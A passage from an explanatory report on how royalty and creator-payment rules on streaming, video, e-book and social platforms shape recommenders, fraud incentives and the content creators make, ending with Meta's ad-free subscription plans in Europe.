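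*New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) analyzes a third rule, which would split each person's fee equally among all the artists they played, however often they played each one. An artist someone heard once on autoplay would earn as much from that person as a favorite they had played 99 times. Labels would then want a recommender to play their songs once to as many people as possible, and would care much less whether anyone wanted to hear them again.

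### Who would gain from a switch?

In *Consequences of platforms' remuneration models for digital content*, Meyn, Kandziora and colleagues (2022) used the listening data of 3,326 people to estimate that a switch to user-centric division at Spotify would move nearly €170 million a year, mostly from mainstream genres to niche ones. Under the current rule, hip-hop gets €109 million in what the University of Hamburg (2022) calls subsidies. Music Business Journal's *The New Model of Artist Remuneration* lists classical music, metal and international rock among the genres that would gain from the switch. Spotify paid out about $7 billion in 2021, so the switch would redirect less than 3% of its payouts.

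France's national music center, the Centre national de la musique, reached similar conclusions in January 2021, using data from Deezer and Spotify. It estimated that royalties would rise by 24% for classical music and fall by 21% for rap. The ten most-streamed artists would lose about 17%, while artists outside the top 10,000 would gain about 5% on average, or a few euros a year at most.

These estimates weaken the claim that user-centric division would rescue struggling musicians. Artists with few listeners earn little under either rule because few subscribers' fees are involved. The change affects genres more. Rap loses money because its fans tend to play a lot of music, not because they care less about it. A switch could therefore lead some labels to invest less in rap and more in classical recordings, but the estimates are based on the assumption that artists and listeners don't change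 their behavior.

### Shorter songs

Both rules pay for streams rather than minutes, which favors short songs. Suppose a subscriber spends 15 hours a month on two-minute pop songs and 15 hours on five-minute jazz pieces. That makes 450 pop streams and 180 jazz streams. Under user-centric division, pop gets $5 of the subscriber's $7 and jazz gets $2. Paying by the second would give each $3.50.

Meyn and colleagues found that differences in song length help explain how much money would move between genres. According to the University of Hamburg's account of the study, jazz, blues and heavy metal lose out because their songs are longer, and songs in almost all genres have become shorter over ten years. That fits the incentive, but artists had other reasons to shorten their songs. Streaming makes it easy to skip a slow introduction, and short videos on apps such as TikTok favor songs that reach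 the chorus quickly. A comparison with a service that paid by the second would help separate these causes.

A recommender could add to the pressure to make songs short. If its engineers count completed plays as successes, short songs have an advantage because people are more likely to finish them. Changing the royalty formula would not remove that advantage.

### Fake listeners

In 2014 the American funk band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of silent tracks, and asked fans to play it on repeat while they slept. Under pro-rata division, each sleeping fan could direct far more money to the band than they paid in fees. User-centric division would have limited each fan to redirecting the part of their own fee that would have gone to other artists.

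In 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, with using bots to stream AI-generated songs. Smith spread the plays over thousands of songs so that no single one would attract attention. According to the prosecutors, he had calculated in 2017 that 1,040 accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would earn around $99,000 a month, or roughly $95 per account. Under user-centric division, an account on a $10 plan could earn at most about $7 a month.

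*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (2025) turns this weakness into a formal test, which a division rule passes if nobody can profit by creating a fake subscriber. User-centric division passes, but pro-rata division does not. The test assumes that the fraudster pays for the account. A thief who takes over an idle subscription pays nothing, and under user-centric division could collect the artists' whole $7 by playing a single song.

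Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, defends pro-rata division on the grounds that services detect and remove large numbers of suspicious streams. In Yu's model, artists can buy fake accounts, each of which can play only so many songs before the service notices. For an artist with hardly any real listeners, a fake account is unprofitable as long as

$$\frac{\text{undetected streams per fake account}}{\text{average streams per real account}}\;\le\;\frac{\text{cost of the fake account}}{\text{part of its fee that goes to artists}}.$$

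If a subscription costs $10, of which artists get $7, and the fraud service charges another $1, fraud is profitable only if a fake account plays more than 11/7, or about 1.57, times as many songs as the average user. On a service where people play an average of 500 songs a month, the fake account would have to play more than about 786 without being detected. Artists with more real listeners have less reason to cheat, because fake streams also reduce the value of their real ones.

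Yu also proves that fraud has a limit even when detection is poor, because each new fake stream makes the others worth less. But if a fake account could play 2,000 songs unnoticed in this example, the limit would be 81% of all streams. At that limit, honest artists would keep about 39% of their previous income.

Yu points out that fraud can make payments more equal by raising the income of the worst-paid artist, though the artists who gain this way are the ones who cheat. A more practical proposal in the same paper is to divide part of the money pro-rata and the rest by subscriber. In the 2,000-song example, a service could prevent fraud only by dividing less than a fifth of the money pro-rata, so the result would be close to user-centric division.

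Fake streams under pro-rata division take money from everyone, so artists have tried to hold services responsible. The rapper RBX sued Spotify in November 2025, alleging that it had failed to stop bots from inflating other artists' streams and reducing everyone else's royalties. A federal judge in California has permanently dismissed the case, according to Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good*. The judge found that Spotify had no duty to protect artists from other people's misconduct, and rejected the theory that it enforced its rules selectively in favor of popular acts. The ruling concerned Spotify's legal duties and does not settle how many streams on Spotify are fake.

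### SoundCloud and Spotify change their payments

SoundCloud, where many independent musicians upload their own music, introduced user-centric division in April 2021 under the name "fan-powered royalties". It began with about 100,000 independent artists, and Warner Music joined the following year. A 2022 study by MIDiA Research with SoundCloud, which had an interest in the result, found that 56% of 118,000 artists earned more than they would have under pro-rata division. The study compared earnings from the streams artists already had and did not measure whether they got more streams. SoundCloud's announcement of the new royalties did not include a new way of recommending songs.

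Spotify kept pro-rata division but changed which tracks can share in the pool. Since early 2024, a track has had to reach 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. Spotify said tracks below that level had been earning an average of three cents a month, often too little for distributors to pass on to artists. It said it would keep none of this money and would distribute it to the eligible tracks.

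The threshold makes a track's 1,000th stream unusually valuable. At the invented rate of $0.004 per stream, a track with 999 streams in a year earns nothing and a track with 1,000 earns $4. Yu argues that this could encourage fraud. The threshold has no effect on cheats who already buy enough streams to clear it, but if it is slightly above the number they would otherwise buy, they buy more to qualify, and in the model every artist ends up worse off. However, Yu treats each track as a separate artist and considers only fairly low thresholds. For someone like Smith, who spread plays thinly over a huge catalog, the threshold could make fraud harder to hide.

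Spotify made two other changes at about the same time. It began charging labels and distributors for tracks with flagrantly artificial streams, which raises the cost of fraud in Yu's formula. It also set a two-minute minimum for noise recordings, such as rain or static, and cut what they earn per stream. Uploaders could previously split an hour of rain into more than a hundred tracks just over 30 seconds long, each of which earned a full royalty. None of these rules requires Spotify to rank songs differently, but its recommender helps determine which new tracks reach 1,000 streams.

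### Deezer's slow move to user-centric division

The French service Deezer, which had argued for user-centric division for years, introduced a compromise with Universal Music in 2023. In this "artist-centric" model, as Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero describe it, streams count double if they go to professional artists, which Deezer defines as those with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners. Streams also count double if the listener actively chose the song, so a stream that meets both conditions counts four times. Deezer also excludes noise from the pool, removes fraudulent streams and limits how many streams one user can contribute.

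Deezer pays labels twice as much for a play the listener asked for as for one its recommender arranged. But the recommender can keep choosing the same songs, because Deezer has not necessarily changed what it trains the recommender to do. Simulations based on the listening of about 150,000 people suggest that an artist-centric model does little for professional artists' income and redistributes less money than user-centric division would.

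The limit on streams per user, which Deezer has set at 1,000 a month, should make fraud less profitable but might not stop it. In the earlier example, where real subscribers play an average of 500 songs, a fake account that reached the limit would still earn about $14 and cost $11.

Deezer now calls this model an intermediate step. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told *Billboard* that it could move everyone to user-centric division by the end of 2027, and about a third of its label partners have agreed (Schlinger, 2026, *Deezer-CEO will bis Ende 2027 auf User Centric umstellen können*). Lanternier said that switching all at once would have had large financial effects and made it very hard to get every rights holder to agree. *Deezer veut changer la façon dont les artistes sont payés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Deezer already distributes about a third of its royalties by user-centric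 division, but that the major labels have not confirmed the timetable. Vocana, a new service for independent music, avoided negotiating a switch by starting with user-centric payouts in November 2026 (Houghton, 2026, *Indie Streamer Vocana Launches With Royalty Calculator*).

Lanternier also said that Deezer has no financial incentive to make the change, because it pays out 70% of its revenue either way. That is true if every label uses the same rule, but the total payout could change if labels used different ones. Suppose Y's label chose user-centric division, X's label stayed with pro-rata division, and the service paid each label its share under the rule it chose. The service would owe $7 to Y and $12.60 to X, or $19.60 out of a pool of $14. If the labels made the opposite choices, it would owe only $8.40.

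A service that pays some labels pro rata and others by the user-centric rule could save money by recommending pro-rata music to people who listen little and user-centric music to people who listen a lot. The contracts may well prevent this, for example by giving each group of labels a separate pool, and there is no evidence that Deezer steers listeners this way. But labels whose fans listen little gain most from user-centric division, so they have the strongest reason to sign first. The terms of a gradual switch therefore matter more than one would expect, given that each rule is neutral on its own.

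### AI-generated music

By July 2026, Deezer was receiving 90,000 AI-generated songs a day, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). Deezer estimated in 2025 that such songs made up only about 0.5% of its streams and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. Because these songs cost little to make, fraudsters can spread fake plays over more tracks, as Smith allegedly did. Under user-centric division, extra tracks would not increase what a fake account could earn.

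Unlike the changes to royalties, Deezer's response to AI-generated music changed the recommender itself. According to a company announcement, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer became the first service to detect and label fully AI-generated songs and exclude them from algorithmic recommendations in 2025. Deezer told RTL that it filters out 99.9% of AI-generated music. It did not have to adopt user-centric division first, since it made this change while still paying most labels under its artist-centric model.

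Keeping fully AI-generated songs out of autoplay protects human artists' royalties however revenue is divided, because those songs then take fewer plays from human artists. Deezer may also have wanted to please its listeners. In a 2026 survey that Ipsos ran for Deezer in eight countries, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music, but only 41% wanted to filter it out.

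Removing fully AI-generated songs from recommendations does not stop people from playing them. Of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one such song in their playlists. In a survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

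## How do payment rules change what creators make?

A payment rule can change a feed even if nobody alters the ranking. A recommender can rank only the videos, books and posts that exist, and creators tend to make more of whatever brings them money or attention. Payment influences creators when they decide what to make, whereas Deezer filters AI-generated songs out of its recommendations after people have uploaded them.

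### Do ads make creators copy each other?

Economists first studied this question in broadcasting. Sun and Zhu (2013), in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, give an example in which 70% of viewers want sports and 30% want history. Two ad-funded channels will both show sports, because half of the sports audience is 35% of viewers, which is more than the whole history audience. A third channel would choose history, because splitting the sports audience three ways would give it only 23% of viewers.

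Later models assume that ads put viewers off, and they predict the opposite. If two channels show sports, viewers can switch from the one with more ads to the other. Viewers of the only history channel have no such alternative, so it might be able to run two ads for every one on a sports channel. If 70 of every 100 viewers are sports fans and 30 are history fans, the history channel would then sell 60 ad views, and each sports channel would sell 35.

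Sun and Zhu tested the first prediction on Sina, a large Chinese website whose blogs carried no ads until 2007. That September, Sina announced that it would place ads on participating blogs and give the bloggers half the revenue, which at first came to about 69 cents per thousand ad views. The company had kept the plan secret, so bloggers could not have prepared for it. From April 2008, anyone whose blog got at least 700 page views a week could apply.

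The researchers analyzed 4.4 million posts by 4,200 bloggers who joined after that date and 26,974 who did not. They counted a post as popular if it carried one of the month's 150 most-viewed tags. The share of popular posts rose from 28% to 41% among participants and stayed at about 12% among nonparticipants. Posts about the stock market, celebrities and sexually suggestive material accounted for about half of the rise. When an earthquake struck Sichuan in May 2008, both groups wrote more about the month's popular topics, but only the nonparticipants returned to their usual level afterward.

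Bloggers chose whether to join, and the ambitious ones might have moved toward popular topics anyway, so Sun and Zhu compared each blogger's posts with their earlier ones. They also used the age of a blog and how often its owner posted to predict who would have enough readers to qualify. Their estimates range from 7 to 13 percentage points. The lower estimates count only changes after each blogger joined, so they miss people who switched topics to qualify.

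Participants also wrote better posts, judging by signs such as bookmarks, length and pictures. Readers with common tastes therefore benefited in two ways, while those with unusual tastes found it harder to find free posts that suited them.

### YouTube's ten-minute rule

*Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) found the reverse on YouTube. In 2015, a video shorter than ten minutes could have one ad break, while a longer one could have any number. Many YouTubers did not know this until that November, when YouTube introduced a tool that made the rule obvious.

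Kerkhof studied more than a million videos by over 15,000 German YouTubers. Those who started making longer videos might simply have cared more about money, so she used the typical length of their videos before the change. Someone who made nine-minute videos could reach the ten minutes needed for more ads much more easily than someone who made four-minute ones, however much either cared about money. Among YouTubers who gained room for more ads, the chance that a video covered mainstream topics (the kind that attract the most views) fell by 20 percentage points, or about half. The drop came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had enough viewers to make the extra ads worthwhile.

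Kerkhof attributes the difference between the two results to how the ads were shown. Sina's ads appeared in a small window that closed within two or three seconds, so they gave readers little reason to leave a blog. YouTube's ads interrupted the video, and a viewer annoyed by three interruptions could find a similar video with one. A YouTuber with an unusual subject faced less of this competition. The audiences of these channels also became more stable, as one would expect if this explanation were right.

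The method assumes that a video's length affects its subject only through the ads. That may not be quite right, since some subjects fill ten minutes more easily than others, and YouTube's watch-time ranking already favored long videos. Videos with more ad breaks got more views but fewer likes per view, so the extra money did not clearly lead to better videos.

### From pay per borrow to pay per page

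Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription, began paying authors per page in July 2015. Until then, it had paid them a fee whenever a subscriber borrowed a book and read at least 10% of it. Shortly before the change, the fee was between $1.33 and $1.40 regardless of the book's length, according to the Authors Guild's *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1*. Some writers had responded to the per-book fee by publishing many short works and excerpts, or by releasing novels one chapter at a time.

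Amazon then began dividing the money by pages read. In its announcement, which BroadwayWorld reproduced, Amazon said authors had asked for payments that better reflected a book's length and how much of it customers read. Authors could now earn more by padding books instead of splitting them. GeekWire describes "book stuffing", in which authors filled a file with other novels and unrelated text up to the limit of 3,000 pages. A link at the front offered a free book on the last page, and at one time, on some devices, Amazon counted every page as read when a reader jumped to the end.

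GeekWire quotes an estimate of up to $15 per reader for such a book, or half a cent a page. At that rate, a 300-page novel would have earned roughly the following:

| How the author publishes the novel | Pay per borrow | Pay per page |
|---|---|---|
| As one book | $1.35 | $1.50 |
| As ten 30-page parts | $13.50 | $1.50 |
| Padded to 3,000 pages, with a link to the end | $1.35 | $15.00 |

The change would hardly have affected an honest novelist's pay. But the payment for a 30-page picture book would have fallen from $1.35 to 15 cents, and the Authors Guild warned that poets and children's writers would earn less.

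Amazon later told authors to keep bonus material to about 10% of a book. It also brought arbitration claims against people it accused of inflating royalties, including one who allegedly used hundreds of fake customer accounts to increase pages read. Amazon's *Kindle+* describes a similar subscription today. Amazon still pays authors by pages read and forbids them from rewarding customers for reading.

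These reports show that some authors adapted quickly to each rule, but not how many books they split or padded. The reports also concern the people most willing to exploit the rules. Per-page payment gives ordinary novelists a reason to write books that readers finish, but reports of scandals wouldn't cover that effect.

### Creator programs on social media

TikTok's Creativity Program, which took effect in May 2023, paid only for videos longer than one minute. *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok* (Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales, 2024) compares random samples of about 10,000 American videos from the month before and the month after. The share lasting over a minute rose from 0.39% to 1.03%, and the median length rose from 13.4 to 14.7 seconds. The share promoting conspiracy theories did not change. Corso and colleagues call the link a correlation, since something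 else could have lengthened videos that spring. The program was also open only to accounts with many followers, so a small shift across all videos could hide a large one among eligible accounts.

Since February 2023, YouTube has paid creators of Shorts, its vertical videos, from a common pool. It adds up the revenue from ads that play between Shorts, sets some aside for music rights, and divides the rest among creators in proportion to their views in each country. Creators keep 45% of their allocation. On longer videos, they keep 55% of the revenue from ads on their own work, and advertisers can pay far more to appear beside a video about mortgages than beside a prank. Under the pooled rule, a view of either earns the same, so creators of Shorts have less reason to choose subjects that advertisers value and more reason to choose whatever gets the most views. This is an inference from the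 rules, and measuring how strongly creators respond would take a study like Kerkhof's.

Creators' earnings also depend on how a platform defines a view for payment. In March 2025 YouTube began counting a view whenever a Short starts to play, but it continued to pay only for views in which people chose to keep watching. If it had paid for every counted view, creators could have earned money from people who scrolled past.

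In July 2023, X began sharing revenue with creators from ads shown among the replies to their posts. An argument with 500 replies had room for many more ads than a joke that people liked and scrolled past. X's ranking also heavily favored replies at the time, so creators had a reason to provoke them even without being paid. Any rise in provocative posts after July 2023 could therefore have come from either the payments or the ranking. In late 2024, X switched to paying creators based on engagement from its paying subscribers. Payments no longer depended directly on ads, but they still rewarded posts that people reacted to.

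Facebook's bonus programs have paid creators based on how many people see and react to their posts. The news site 404 Media reported in 2024 that people in India, Vietnam and elsewhere were mass-producing strange AI-generated images to earn these bonuses. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), DiResta and Goldstein examined about 120 pages that posted such images. One image got 40 million views. Some of these pages sent people to websites full of ads or tried to defraud them, so they had a motive even without a bonus from Facebook. The pages also depended on Facebook's feed, which showed the images to people who had never followed them.

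*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models how a platform might use pay to manage AI-generated material. It sets a creator's income from an item on topic $x$ at

$$(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\gamma$ is the platform's share of revenue, $p(x)$ measures how many people want the topic and $q(x)$ how much content there is about it. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly crowding reduces income.

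Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and each item on a topic earns its creator $1. If AI tools quadruple the number of items, each one earns 50 cents. Creators who spend 80 cents making each item will stop, while those who spend 5 cents generating each one with AI will continue. Total revenue from the topic doubles in this formula, and so does the platform's income from it, unless the new items drive people away. A platform that pays by views may therefore be slow to limit AI-generated items.

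In July 2025, YouTube clarified that mass-produced videos do not qualify for payment, and Meta said it would cut both pay and reach for accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work. The reduced reach also makes these accounts' posts less useful for attracting people to other websites.

### What happens when creators compete for attention?

Game theorists study how creators would respond to a ranking if each tried to get as much attention as possible. In Hron and Krauth (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, the competition is an "exposure game". Each creator $i$ chooses content $s_i$, and a viewer with taste $c$ sees it with probability

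$$\frac{e^{\,c\cdot s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,c\cdot s_j/\tau}}.$$

The product $c\cdot s_i$ measures how well the content suits the viewer. $\tau$ sets how much the recommender explores, meaning how often it shows people something other than the best match. If two items score 1 and 0.5 for a viewer, the better match gets 99% of the showings when $\tau$ is 0.1, but only 52% when $\tau$ is 5.

When a recommendation system does little exploration, creators can gain by being the best match for a small group. With heavy exploration, being a slightly worse match barely reduces their exposure, so they do best by being moderately relevant to everyone, and their work converges on the average taste. A company that randomizes its feed to give unknown creators a chance could therefore end up with more uniform content. Hron and Krauth also found a strong link between exploration and content diversity when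 they ran their model on film and music data.

Creators are more likely to specialize when costs rise steeply with quality. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt measure an item's quality by the length of a vector and set its cost to that length raised to the power $\beta$. If two groups of viewers have unrelated tastes, content that is equally good for both needs a vector $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as content that is just as good for only one, so it costs $2^{\beta/2}$ times as much. When $\beta$ is 1.5, serving both groups costs 1.7 times as much and brings twice the viewers, so creators make broad content. When $\beta$ is 3, it costs 2.8 times as much, so they specialize. Doubling everyone's pay per view would lead creators to spend more on quality, but it would not change the $\beta$ at which they start to specialize.

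Creators can also invest in tricks such as misleading thumbnails, which Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier study in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024). In a simplified version of their model, a viewer's engagement is quality plus tricks, the viewer's benefit is quality minus tricks, and viewers leave if the benefit is negative. If tricks cost nothing, a creator whose work has quality 4 will add 4 units of tricks, and one whose work has quality 2 will add 2. Ranking by engagement then puts the better work first, but viewers get no benefit from either.

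If the platform showed the items at random, creators would gain no extra exposure from tricks, and viewers would keep the benefit. But creators would also have less reason to invest in quality, so random ordering is better for users only under some conditions. The model also predicts that good work and clickbait often go together, because viewers tolerate more tricks from creators whose work is worth watching. Making tricks harder to use can therefore lower the quality people consume, since creators need less quality to make up for them.

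*Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao et al., 2023) studies payment rules that platforms commonly use, under which creators earn more when their work does better and the total payout never falls when anyone improves. It proves that under such rules, users lose a constant fraction of the benefit they could have had.

Paying the two sports channels by audience leaves 30% of viewers with nothing to watch. If the platform instead paid each channel for the viewers who would have nothing suitable without it, two identical sports channels would earn nothing, because viewers of either could watch the other. One would therefore switch to history and be paid for 30% of the audience, and the other would then be paid for the remaining 70%. Yao and colleagues propose a family of similar rules, in which a creator's pay depends on how much better their content is than the next-best alternatives.

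Such a rule could change the supply of content without changing the ranking, but creators might hate it. Someone who made an excellent sports video could lose most of the payment because a stranger uploaded one almost as good. The platform would also have to estimate which videos viewers regard as substitutes, using the same viewer behavior that makes ranking difficult.

### Memberships and niche content

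Some creators earn money directly from their fans. Patreon and Substack were built around such payments, and YouTube added paid channel memberships in 2018. *Content-hosting platforms* (Casner and Teh, 2022) compares these "membership" services with "discovery" services, which recommend content and sell ads. Creators in the model choose between broad content, which suits many people, few of whom would pay extra for it, and niche content, which suits fewer people who will pay more.

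In an example with invented numbers, content suits a share $\lambda$ of the people who see it. Each viewer it suits brings in $a$ from ads and an average of $b(1-\lambda)$ from memberships, so each showing earns

$$\lambda\,\bigl[a+b(1-\lambda)\bigr].$$

Creators have another reason to make broad content if the recommender shows content more often when it suits more people, as in Casner and Teh's model. The table gives the most profitable $\lambda$ when ads earn 40 cents per viewer and $b$ is $1 for weak memberships, $1 for memberships alone, and $2 for strong memberships. In the last column, the number of showings is proportional to $\lambda$.

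| Creator's income | Ranking ignores breadth | Ranking favors breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Ads only | 100% | 100% |
| Ads and weak memberships | 70% | 93% |
| Ads and strong memberships | 60% | 80% |
| Memberships only | 50% | 67% |

Memberships lead to more specialized content under both rankings. But the ranking matters about as much, since creators with strong memberships make broader content under the second ranking than creators with weak memberships do under the first.

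Casner and Teh find that a monopoly platform that already recommends content always gains by adding memberships. But a membership service may lose money by adding recommendations, because creators then compete for recommendations and make less of what their fans would pay for. When platforms compete, their recommenders favor broad content as strongly as possible.

Niche content isn't necessarily better for anyone. A small, devoted audience might pay for lectures on Byzantine history or for conspiracy theories, and in the model, both count as a good match.

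Fan payments can also change the ranking, because showing a video today may win its creator a follower who pays for years. *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) models a platform that earns from both ads and followers, and finds that considering only immediate revenue can be costly. A company that takes a cut of memberships may therefore promote a newcomer over a star whose video would earn more from ads that day.

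### Changing the pay and keeping the ranking

Creators also respond to the ranking when the platform does not pay them. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report an eight-day experiment in January 2021 on a video app that does not pay uploaders. For a random 10% of users, the app stopped recommending a group of highly popular creators who made up less than 0.05% of all creators. Compared with a control group, these users spent 1.34% less time watching and uploaded 2.71% more videos, but their own videos did not become more popular.

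Zeng and colleagues suggest that seeing too many stars discourages people from posting. The users also had slightly more free time, which might explain some of the extra uploads. In either case, changing the ranking altered the supply of videos while pay stayed the same.

Even professional creators get most of their money from sources other than platform payouts. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* cites a projection that sponsors will provide 59% of American social media creators' revenue in 2026, platform payouts 24.4%, and commissions on sales through creators' links 8.2%. Sponsors pay for reach, which depends on the platform's ranking. *Content Contribution for Revenue Sharing and Reputation in Social Media* (Tang, Gu and Whinston, 2012) also treats exposure and reputation as the main incentives and shared revenue as an extra.

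Suppose a creator earns $1,000 a month in those proportions and considers making more careful videos that would attract 30% fewer viewers. If income from sponsors and sales falls in line with the audience, the creator loses about $200 a month. To offset that loss, the platform would have to raise its payment from $244 to about $446 despite the smaller audience. A better payment rule might still persuade creators to make the more careful videos if they have no sponsors or are undecided between the two kinds.

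Weibo, a Chinese social network, has come close to testing what happens when payments change but the ranking stays the same. Its users can write annotations that correct misleading posts. In May 2025 the company began paying 5 to 50 yuan (roughly $0.70 to $7) for the first approved annotation on a post, while continuing to control review and display separately. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, compared the 90 days after payments began with a forecast based on the 90 days before.

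| Daily average | Before | After | Forecast without payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations written | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 |
| Annotations displayed | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Quality (out of 5) | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 |

Payment led people to write well over twice as many corrective annotations as expected, and the quality matched the forecast. But the number that Weibo displayed did not clearly exceed the forecast, and each annotation drew fewer likes, comments and reposts than before.

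This was not an experiment, and forecasts made from a short, rising trend can be far off. Lin and colleagues also recorded only annotations that were visible when they collected the data, so they could have missed some that Weibo had displayed earlier. Sina's bloggers, by contrast, needed no one's approval to publish, so changes in what they wrote reached their existing readers.

Platforms can also reward creators with exposure instead of cash. In *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, Nguyen (2025) finds that guaranteeing new creators an audience early on is the best use of viewers' limited attention. But giving creators exposure may mean that viewers have to sit through videos they don't want.

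*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* models an ad-funded platform that rewards creators with exposure and cash. Under a mild condition, the platform motivates less able creators with exposure alone and pays the most able ones cash once their audience is large enough. When ads become more profitable, each minute of viewers' attention is worth more to the platform, so it pays creators more cash and recommends fewer videos that viewers don't want.

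## What happens when a platform sells an ad-free plan?

One test proposed earlier was to check whether subscribers to a platform's ad-free plan get a different ranking than users who see ads. Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube all sell such plans. Meta's plan for Facebook and Instagram is the best documented, because European regulators have been arguing with the company about it since 2023.

### Meta's "pay or consent" plan

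Meta introduced its ad-free plan to satisfy privacy law, not to improve its feeds. European courts and regulators had ruled that it needed users' explicit consent to use their data for personalized ads. In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a company could charge people who refuse consent an appropriate fee for an equivalent service, according to Bruegel's *The 'pay-or-consent' challenge for platform regulators*. That November, Meta began asking European users to consent or pay. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 in phone apps, where Apple and Google take a commission, according to Meta's *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in Europe* (2023).

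The Digital Markets Act also requires a gatekeeper that wants to combine people's data from several services to offer those who refuse a less personalized but equivalent alternative. In July 2024 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's paid plan did not meet this requirement, Fortune (2024) reported. In November Meta responded by cutting the price to €5.99 on the web and €7.99 in apps. It also added a free option with less personalized ads, which it selects using what a person sees in the current session and a few facts such as age, gender and location. This option also has ad breaks that people cannot skip for a few seconds.

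The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for the original two-way choice, as SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports. Meta is appealing, and argues in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025) that the Commission ignored the 2023 court ruling. But Meta also agreed to redesign its choice screens, and the new ones appeared in January 2026. A Commission spokesman welcomed the change but said it did not automatically close the case, according to LexisNexis.

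BEUC, the European federation of consumer organizations, is less satisfied. In *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), it objects that Meta first asks people to choose between paying and seeing ads, and mentions less personalized ads only to those who choose ads. BEUC wants the Commission to impose recurring fines until Meta complies.

Meta sells a similar plan in Britain for £2.99 a month on the web and £3.99 in apps, according to The Keyword's *Meta rolls out £2.99 ad-free subscription for UK users*. The EU dispute is about the data Meta uses to choose ads, so Meta could comply without changing how it orders ordinary posts.

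### How many people pay?

Most people seem unwilling to pay for a social network they can use for free. Bruegel cites a survey of 11,151 people in which only 9% said they would pay €5 a month to keep using Facebook if it started charging. The question was hypothetical, so actual uptake of an optional plan could be higher or lower. In *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), the European Commission said it planned to collect evidence on uptake once Meta had introduced its new screens. Advertising brought in over 97% of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, so subscriptions brought in less than 3%.

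YouTube has sold an ad-free plan since 2015 and raised its US price to $13.99 a month in 2023. In March 2025 it reported 125 million subscribers to its Premium and Music plans, including people on free trials. More than two billion people use YouTube each month, so at most about 6% of them subscribed. YouTube shares Premium income with creators according to how much subscribers watch their videos, so a creator earns more when a subscriber watches them for longer, even though YouTube collects the same fee.

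X introduced its ad-free tier, Premium+, in October 2023 at $16 a month, and by early 2025 it was charging about $40 in the United States. Subscriptions have also raised the ranking of subscribers' own posts, which has little to do with removing ads. The code that Twitter published in March 2023 multiplied a post's score if its author was a paying subscriber, by four when it was shown to the author's followers and by two when it was shown to anyone else. X has also advertised higher placement for subscribers' replies. The company was selling visibility, so it steered what other people saw in return for subscription revenue rather than ad revenue.

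### Do subscribers see different posts?

In its March 2026 compliance report, Meta (2026) says the absence of ads is "the only difference" subscribers experience and that it continues to personalize everything else on Facebook and Instagram. Taken literally, this means Meta orders ordinary posts the same way whether or not someone pays.

Meta has a legal reason to say that subscribers get the same feed without ads. It presents the subscription as the equivalent alternative that the Digital Markets Act requires, and a visibly different feed might weaken that argument. The law may therefore discourage Meta from trying a ranking designed for subscribers. Meta leaves out details that would matter to an auditor, such as whether the ranking weights are identical and whether it tests changes on subscribers separately.

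People who pay for an ad-free plan probably use the service differently from everyone else, so comparing the two groups' feeds would not show whether the plan itself changes what the platform recommends. Subscribers may be heavier users, for instance, and a personalized recommender would show them different posts even if it ignored their plan. A better audit would follow the same accounts before, during and after a subscription. Auditors could also create pairs of accounts that behave identically and buy a subscription for one account in each pair.

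*Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues, 2026) examines how an ad-free subscription affects the data that platforms hold, not how they rank content. Two of the researchers opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook and X from within the EU, used them with ads, and then subscribed to the ad-free plans for a month. They used their legal right to request copies of their personal data before subscribing, three weeks into the subscription and a week after it ended. They sorted the 365 files into those that concerned only advertising, those unrelated to it and those that served several purposes.

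| Platform | Advertising-only files | Removed during the subscription | Other files | Removed during the subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 7 | 4 | 72 | 0 |
| Facebook | 12 | 5 | 191 | 0 |
| X | 6 | 0 | 77 | 0 |

The files that Instagram and Facebook removed included records of which advertisers had used a person's information. Both platforms kept a list of categories that Meta had inferred about each user to help advertisers reach them, but added nothing to it. X kept recording some activity in other mobile apps, such as installs and logins, in a file meant for measuring the effects of ads.

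Mousavi and colleagues found no meaningful change in the exported files unrelated to advertising, so Meta and X apparently kept collecting the same kinds of information about what subscribers did on their services. This is consistent with subscribers and other users sharing a recommender, but a company could also use the same records to produce two different rankings, so the study cannot show whether the order of posts changed. It covered only two people's accounts, and outsiders cannot check that the files were complete.

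The researchers also surveyed 255 people in the EU. While 69% thought a platform should collect less data about subscribers to an ad-free plan, only 17% thought it would.

### One ranking for two kinds of customers

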